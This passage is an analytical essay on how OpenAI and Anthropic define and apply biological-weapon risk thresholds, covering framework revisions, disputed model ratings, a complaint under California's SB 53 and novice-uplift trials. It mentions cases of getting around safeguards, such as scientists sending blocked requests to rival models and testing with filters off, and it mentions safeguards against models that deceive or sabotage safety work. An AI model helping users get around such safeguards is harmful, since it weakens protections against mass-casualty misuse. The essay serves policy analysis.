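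Goldman and Kahn reported a larger change. They wrote that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model rated above Medium but would now release High models with safeguards. In practice, the two rules are more similar than this suggests. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI planned to run the same tests on a model with and without its safety measures, and only the score with them had to be Medium or lower for release. A model that scored High without its safety training could therefore be released if the training lowered its score to Medium or below.

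The 2025 version replaced this second score with a Safeguards Report, in which staff argue that the protections are good enough and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether it agrees. This seems better for biology, since a low score that comes from refusals, like gpt-oss-120b's, doesn't show what an attacker could do after getting past the refusals. But outsiders can check a score more easily than an internal judgment that safeguards are sufficient.

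OpenAI also narrowed its 2023 promise to test fine-tuned copies of its models. Under the 2025 text, staff should tailor their testing to the access an attacker would have, and fine-tuning is mentioned as an example for models whose weights OpenAI releases. This supports Adler's complaint that OpenAI had dropped the requirement for other models. However, Goldman and Kahn quote him as "overall happy" with the update.

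#### When a rival releases a dangerous model

The most criticized addition lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the change, lists the conditions. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed. It would also have to publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

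Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Marcus told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone".

The conditions address part of this concern. OpenAI can't use the clause secretly without breaking it, and it has to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival it is responding to. The weak point is that OpenAI itself judges the effect on overall risk. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, the extra danger from a second one may look small, and the same would be true of a third. Each company could then relax its safeguards in good faith while the total danger kept growing.

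However, the clause can't make a model look less dangerous, because it affects only the safeguards. OpenAI would still have to rate the model High.

#### What the text guarantees

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, analysed the new framework with a method from the study of design that grades how strongly an object pushes people to act. An object *demands* an action if people cannot work around it and *requests* the action if they can. It may also encourage, discourage or merely allow an action. They applied these grades to the clauses affecting OpenAI's chief executive, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

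They concluded that the framework requests tests for only a few of the 24 kinds of AI risk in an MIT database, and requires none. They also concluded that it encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones. The clearest support for the conclusion about the chief executive is OpenAI's statement that its leadership can decide without the advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster".

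The finding about Medium models is less convincing as a criticism of the 2025 revision. Coggins and colleagues infer the encouragement from the removal of the word and point out that OpenAI had released o1 with a Medium rating, but it did so under the 2023 framework, which also allowed the release of Medium models. The paper covers only the 2025 version, so it can't show that the rules became looser.

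They also argue that the framework can't demand anything because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no written policy ever demands anything. A policy's force depends on whether someone can enforce it, and since January 2026 California law has required OpenAI to follow the framework it publishes. Their broader point still holds, because if a rule only requests something, the company can depart from it without rewriting it, and outsiders comparing two versions of the text would see no change.

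### Anthropic's route to CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has revised its policy more often. It published the first version in September 2023 and the fifth, version 3.0, in February 2026. It updated its policy page again in May 2026 and had another version by July.

Anthropic described its original Responsible Scaling Policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which it would introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) set a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model would reach if it could meaningfully assist someone with a basic technical background.

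Version 3.0 has separate thresholds for non-novel and novel weapons, now called CB-1 and CB-2, and neither covers nuclear or radiological weapons any longer. CB-1 still concerns people with basic technical training, but Anthropic specified that the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage, so help with a weapon that could kill only a few people would not count. This requirement seems to have had little effect on ratings so far. According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had likely crossed CB-1.

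The wording for novel weapons changed more between February and the summer, from significantly helping an expert-backed team to replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic could have shown whether this made a difference by rating Mythos 5 under both wordings. The evidence was already in the system card, so the comparison would have taken a paragraph.

#### What follows from crossing a threshold

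Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy changed the consequences of crossing a threshold more than the definitions of the thresholds. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic calls this a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. More careful companies would then lose their chance to do safety research and influence the field, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

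Press coverage was less sympathetic. Semafor described the rewrite as easing safety restrictions to avoid slowing development. Anthropic's argument is coherent, but every developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can make it, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Anthropic partly answers this by promising to follow its recommendations when it is confident that other developers are doing the same.

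Anthropic's plans are close to its recommendations for non-novel weapons, and it expects to meet both. The gap is much wider for novel weapons. Anthropic recommends protections that would make even well-resourced groups unlikely to steal a model or reliably get past its safeguards, while it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses.

A model that crosses CB-2 gets less protection than Anthropic itself thinks the industry should provide. This also makes it cheaper for Anthropic to admit that a model has crossed the threshold than it was under the old design, so there is less reason to suspect that it kept Mythos 5 below CB-2 to save money.

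#### No fixed tests

Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of its safety policy that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy* (2026) noted that the company had grown less certain about how to measure thresholds, particularly in biology. Instead of fixed tests, Anthropic asks developers to make a strong argument for safety. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would like third parties to judge the arguments.

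The admission is honest, given how quickly the older tests stopped being informative, but it makes a change of criteria harder to detect. In May 2025, Stein-Perlman and others could criticize the thresholds Anthropic had published, such as the unreachable factor of five. A company that publishes no thresholds in advance will face less criticism of this kind, even if its reasoning is worse.

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving its safeguards. In the same policy, it says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. It makes no such promise about capability thresholds, which it could be tempted to raise because a model had reached them.

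### The missing warning about LAB-Bench

Sometimes a company keeps the same test but changes how it interprets the result. Anthropic did this with LAB-Bench when its May 2025 system card dropped the warning it had given three months earlier that the test could no longer rule out danger. If the test could not rule out danger for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a score below the threshold was no more reassuring for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which were at least as capable.

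The two statements can be reconciled. Opus 4 missed the threshold only because of the part on interpreting scientific figures, which was not saturated. But a novice trying to make a weapon has little need for a model that reads charts as well as an expert does. If this is why the models were "below the threshold", the result depended on the part of the test that matters least. Anthropic didn't offer this explanation or any other.

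The omission had no effect on the safeguards for Opus 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-3 anyway. It probably had little effect on those for Sonnet 4, since Anthropic had other evidence from red-teaming and its planning trial. The omission mostly harmed readers, who would have taken the result as some reassurance when Anthropic had already said it provided none.

This is a small understatement by the definition used here. It is unusually easy to prove because Anthropic wrote and published both documents. The cause may be innocent, such as different people writing the two reports. One sentence repeating the earlier warning would have prevented it.

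An outside tester that runs the same tests on successive models gives readers a check on changing criteria. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares OpenAI's November 2026 model with earlier ones on SecureBio's own biology benchmarks, which OpenAI did not choose. It found "mixed changes" and no distinct jump in ability.

The comparison also revealed a problem that a single model's scores might have hidden. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused one set of dangerous requests that earlier models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused more often. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after getting access and four days before the public release.

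### The reported downgrade of GPT-5

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* (2026) summarizes a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report on how OpenAI handled the biological risks of GPT-5. According to the report, OpenAI flagged GPT-5 internally as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn. Employees had continued to find problematic answers after the release.

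In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI had already said publicly that it would treat gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before answering, as High for biological and chemical risk, as a precaution and without definitive evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* (2026) describes the internal label as "potentially high-risk", which is close to the public rating. The new allegation is that OpenAI later lowered the rating. The Decoder doesn't explain exactly what was lowered or why.

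OpenAI might have withdrawn GPT-5's High classification for biological risk, or changed the rating of only one version, since the system card applied the classification to the thinking version. It might instead have lowered an internal estimate of the risk remaining after safeguards, which its 2025 framework requires staff to assess separately. OpenAI was still treating new models as High on biology in November 2025, when it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, with the safeguards it used for GPT-5. This makes it less likely that the company had abandoned the classification for the whole GPT-5 family.

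If OpenAI withdrew the High classification without announcing it, the change would fail the test of notice, and probably the test of showing the evidence. If it lowered only an internal rating and kept the public classification and safeguards, its public position was more cautious than its own staff's view, which is the opposite of understatement.

A lower rating could also have been right. OpenAI had never claimed to have proof that GPT-5 could help a novice, so new evidence might reasonably have changed its view. But no such evidence appears in the accounts of the Journal's report.

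#### What users received

*Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes the Journal's other findings in more detail. Hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, and OpenAI said most of the requests were about poisons. Some users got patient instructions at about a high school level. Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate". The Journal's sources included current and former employees of the major AI companies, policy advisers, and researchers who study biological weapons.

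Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because frequent refusals would block health researchers. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers such requests to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. It also said it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information.

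These exchanges mainly show that the safeguards sometimes failed, although Business Today reports that they blocked most of the requests. A High rating concerns what a model could do for a novice without its safeguards, so a safeguard failure doesn't by itself show that the rating was wrong.

The answers have some bearing on the rating, since OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice. Accurate instructions that a beginner can follow are evidence that it could, but not strong evidence. Nobody is reported to have made anything with them, the same information may have been easy to find elsewhere, and many poisons could not cause the thousands of deaths that OpenAI's framework addresses. If OpenAI had already seen the experts' reviews when it lowered the rating, it should have explained why they did not change its mind. Pearl reports only that the reviews came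 "later".

Three outlets carried these claims, but they all relied on the same Journal investigation, so their agreement adds no independent support.

OpenAI was much more open about raising Astra's cyber rating. In August 2026 it disclosed that the model might be Critical, one day after reaching that conclusion, and in September it published the confirmed rating. Readers could see the date, direction and reason for each change. Raising a rating makes a company look careful, so it is easier to be open about than lowering one, but OpenAI's handling of Astra still shows that it can announce a change promptly.

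### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's accusation under SB 53 concerns cybersecurity, but it raises the question of whether a company may decide what its own rule means when it has to apply it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the complaint in February, days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

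OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards are needed only when a High cyber rating comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified what it meant in the model's system card.

The framework gives some support to both sides. Its table of thresholds lists the risks of a High cyber model in one column and the safeguards it needs in another. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears only in the risks column, where OpenAI explains how an autonomous model could get around the company's own controls. The safeguards column lists protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. On a plain reading, the Midas Project is right that a High rating is enough to require those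 safeguards.

OpenAI can argue that the safeguard is meant for the risk beside it, so it makes no sense without autonomy. A separate passage on long-range autonomy is harder to interpret. As a "potential response", it calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in *any* tracked category. Read literally, this would cover models that are High only for biology, but it would support OpenAI if it is advice on what to do about an autonomous model. So the framework as a whole is less clear than Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, suggested when he wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him.

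The Midas Project also objected that, even if OpenAI's interpretation is correct, OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI admitted that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Righetti found the same problem in the biology tests for o1-preview, where OpenAI used uncertain evidence to conclude that the model lacked an ability.

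The timing of the clarification is the strongest part of the complaint. OpenAI explained its rule in the system card of the first model the rule applied to, and the explanation excused that model. OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release, as SB 53 allows. Critics could then have objected to a weaker policy, but not to a broken promise. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it until it publishes a change.

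OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

The biological thresholds leave at least as much room for interpretation, since they depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly". If a company can decide what those words mean in the system card of the model it is judging, it will rarely be caught violating a law that requires it to follow its own framework.

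## Whether the low ratings were wrong

Most of the criticism so far concerns whether a company had good grounds for a low rating, given what it knew and published at the time. Whether the rating was correct depends on how much the model could help a novice, so later evidence is also relevant.

The most useful later evidence on the models that people argued about in 2024 and 2025 is a single laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest of its kind.

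### 153 novices in a laboratory

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, with safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

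The models available in the trial included o3, the Gemini 2.5 series and Claude Sonnet 4, and so all three that Greenblatt suspected of having crossed their companies' thresholds. Righetti, who had criticized the tests of o1-preview, was one of the trial's two senior researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI developers founded, helped fund the trial and commented on its design but had no authority over the design.

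A researcher who worked on the trial writes in a post for METR (2026) that it was needed because OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew whether a novice could use that ability in a laboratory.

The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether people completed the three core tasks:

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
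|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| What outside experts and forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| What happened | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Slightly fewer people succeeded with the models than without them, although the experts and forecasters had expected the models to more than double the success rate.

#### What nine successes can show

Only nine of the 153 people finished, which makes the comparison very weak. Five people in the internet group finished, so the group with models would have needed about 13 finishers for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

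The researchers' sample would have been large enough if their assumptions had been right. At the success rates they saw, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

About 95% of novices failed to complete the tasks, even though they had some of the best models of mid-2025, a working laboratory and up to 156 hours. Their job was also easier than an attacker's, because they didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. OpenAI said of o1-preview that making a threat takes hands-on skills the models can't replace. A year later, that looks roughly right for novices, although OpenAI had no such evidence when it said so.

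#### The estimate of 1.4

Because so few people finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that pools the results of all five tasks and accounts for differences in people's skill. It estimates that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. The researchers did this analysis after the fact, though other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates.

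A defender of the low ratings can point out that the best estimate is a modest gain and that a tripling is very unlikely. Even the top of the interval is below 2.8, the multiple that Anthropic had treated as acceptable in its planning trial for Claude Opus 4. However, Anthropic set that threshold for scores on a written plan, and it doesn't apply directly to laboratory work.

A critic can reply that the interval includes a doubling. The researchers put the chance that the models helped at all at about 85%. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a ratio scale, the interval also implies about a one in eight chance that the models more than doubled success. However, gains on separate steps don't seem to have multiplied. Three independent steps that each became 1.42 times as likely would make the whole sequence almost three times as likely, but the same statistical model estimates a ratio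 of only 1.32 for the core tasks (0.69 to 2.35). The steps aren't independent, because people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others.

Other results point towards a real but limited benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% without, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but leaving out the others can undo the balance that random assignment creates. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, but these results are not independent, because the same people did all the steps. Marcus's five coins have the same weakness. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary by the organisation that ran the trial, calls the pattern "a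 positive trend".

The paper's abstract says that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". Strictly, that goes a little beyond the data, as "at most" did in OpenAI's study of GPT-4, because the 95% interval for the main outcome runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. But the abstract gives the interval for the pooled estimate and describes the benefit as modest, so it is unlikely to mislead readers.

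#### Novices who used the models badly

The participants may not have got the most out of the models. They had four hours of general training, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong in an experiment. People who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

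The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't catch. In the DNA assembly task they often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. People with models asked for materials sooner than the internet group did, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

Whether this makes the trial too reassuring depends on the threat. If the concern is ordinary beginners, the trial should include their clumsy use of chatbots. A patient attacker with better tools might get much more from the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate worst-case risk.

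### Larger gains when the answer is text

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison done entirely on computers. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having models and only the internet. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one long task each under one of the two conditions. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The models were again from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

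The novices did better with models on seven of the eight sets of tasks. These three show the range:

| | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | No score |

On the two multiple-answer tests, beginners with models beat specialists without them. The long virology task showed no gain, but this is weak evidence that models don't help, because the researchers gave everyone the key published paper and accidentally left out a section of the instructions, and some models refused to answer.

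Researchers who worry about a risk can also overstate their results. The paper's abstract says that novices with models were 4.16 times "more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The abstract also says that most participants "reported little difficulty" getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. The underlying finding, that 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty, is weaker, because people can have difficulty without mentioning it.

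Even after those corrections, the gain is far larger than the one in the laboratory. A likely reason is that a novice can pass on a model's written answer without understanding it. On most of the tests with comparable data, the best model alone scored higher than the novices who were using models, so the novices' involvement mostly lowered the scores. In the laboratory, a novice has to recognise bad advice and carry out the good advice.

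The laboratory trial weakens the critics' use of written tests as a sign of danger. Righetti, Stein-Perlman and others were right that strong scores couldn't support a low rating, but the trial suggests that the scores weren't good evidence for a high one either, because much of the models' knowledge didn't help novices do the laboratory work.

### The sceptics' case

Some researchers had doubted the danger from the start. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the 2024 review that found no meaningful increase in risk from the models of its day, argues roughly as follows:

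1. To show that a model raises biological risk, one needs a sound account of how it would lead to harm and a reliable way to test that account.
2. The few studies that compared models with the internet found no significant gain.
3. Information is an early step, and an attacker still needs materials, equipment and skill.
4. So the available evidence doesn't support the popular concern.

The second premise has the problem Marcus pointed out in the GPT-4 study, which is that a small trial can easily miss a real effect. The review also slightly overstates the premise. A table caption says every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but the table lists the significance of Anthropic's "minor uplift" for Claude 3 as unclear. Some contributors worked for Cohere and Mistral, which develop language models, and others were at universities including Stanford, Princeton and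 MIT.

A deeper disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. The review's conclusion opens with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and on that view a company should presume that its model is harmless until good tests show otherwise. Anthropic did the opposite with Claude Opus 4, applying safeguards because it could no longer rule out the danger. Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Needless filters annoy scientists, while a missed danger could kill a great many people, which is a reason for precaution even when the sceptics are probably right about the facts.

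The review's claim that models add little to what people can find online no longer holds for written tasks, where newer trials show beginners using models outscoring experts. Its doubts about the later steps have held up better. The review criticized the lack of studies on whether better access to information helps with the rest of the process, and Hong and colleagues have since tested part of that link and found it weak. The contributors called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and wrote that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

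### Scientists who used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic says it knows of no other private company that has published such evidence. It banned the accounts and did not name the institutions or countries.

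News reports said that the company had "blocked" the activity, which is true of the accounts but only partly true of the work:

| Case | What Claude's safeguards did |
|---|---|
| Grant application to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the requests, which the scientists' software later sent to rival models |
| Weeks of planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential | Kept the researcher on older, weaker models |
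| Grant application on how a family of viruses evades immunity | Didn't block it, and Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
| Two projects on designing or altering toxins | Mostly didn't intervene |

Anthropic says the last result was by design, because its filters mainly stop novices from getting help with known weapons.

These cases show that people with real laboratories want to use the models for risky research, and that some of them hide who they are to do it. They can't show how much the models helped, because there is no comparison group and nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without Claude. The ChatGPT exchanges that the Wall Street Journal reported in July also lack a comparison group. Anthropic picked the cases as its most notable and is the only party that has seen the conversations. It doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, and much of the work could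 equally lead to vaccines or medicines.

One case bears on the disputed rating of Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released without ASL-3 safeguards. The researcher planning pandemic-related experiments used Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the models gave mainly clerical help and couldn't do expert-level biology. If that is right, Sonnet 4 was not very dangerous when experts used it. But this is Anthropic's own estimate, and the dispute over Sonnet 4 was about beginners. The case also shows a practical effect of low ratings, since the researcher ended up using the models with lighter safeguards.

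The coverage made the findings sound worse than they were. Anthropic had also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, and found about 35 research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science". Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reported that all 35 involved potentially concerning activity. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, mentioned weapons but kept the word "possible".

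### The disputed ratings, model by model

The laboratory trial can't separate one model from another, because participants used whichever they liked. For most of the disputed models, the evidence is therefore about a group or comes from comparison with a stronger model:

| Model | Disputed rating or claim | Evidence about novices | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | "At most a mild uplift" | No laboratory trial, but newer models gave modest help | Probably |
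| o1-preview and o1 | Medium | The same | Probably |
| o3 | Below High | In the laboratory trial | Probably, with real doubt |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Below the critical level | In the laboratory trial | Probably, with real doubt |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No ASL-3 safeguards | In the laboratory trial, and 1.7 times the internet score in Anthropic's planning trial | Probably, with real doubt |
| gpt-oss-120b | Below High, even after fine-tuning | No trial, but about level with o3 or weaker on OpenAI's tests | As likely as o3's |
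| Grok 4 | None published at launch | No trial, since Hong and colleagues blocked xAI's models | Unknown |

Greenblatt had guessed that o3 had a 35% chance of meeting the definition of High. By a rough calculation, the trial's main result alone should lower that to about 18%. This assumes that a model deserves a High rating if it doubles a novice's odds of completing the core tasks. The main result, four successes with the models and five without, is about 2.4 times as likely if the models made no difference as if they doubled the odds. The better results on cell culture and on the intermediate steps would raise the estimate again.

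The calculation also depends on what counts as High. OpenAI's definition requires "meaningful" help, and no company has said how large a gain in the laboratory that would be. Whether a gain of 1.4 times is meaningful might depend on how many people are expected to try to make a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues note that the field has no agreed answer. Until it has one, neither critics nor OpenAI can prove whether a rating like o3's was right.

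The trial is also evidence about the precautionary classifications. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 throughout and GPT-5 for the last two weeks, and the best estimate is that the available models gave novices at most a moderate advantage. The precautions may have been unnecessary for novices, at least for laboratory work, though neither company had claimed to have proof that they were needed.

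None of this carries over to the models of 2026. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make fewer mistakes with sequences and procedures, where their participants struggled most. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with a 2026 model, or of experts with any model. The closest evidence on experts comes from written exercises, such as a trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 PhD biologists. Those with the model averaged 0.64, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but none of the plans was fully workable.

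Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current ones. It launched Claude Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked", according to its post on the model's safeguards. The lack of a newer trial with novices matters most for Google, because Anthropic and OpenAI already apply their stronger safeguards to their leading models. The 2025 trial gives some support to Google's view that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below its critical level, but none to its claim that later models were too.
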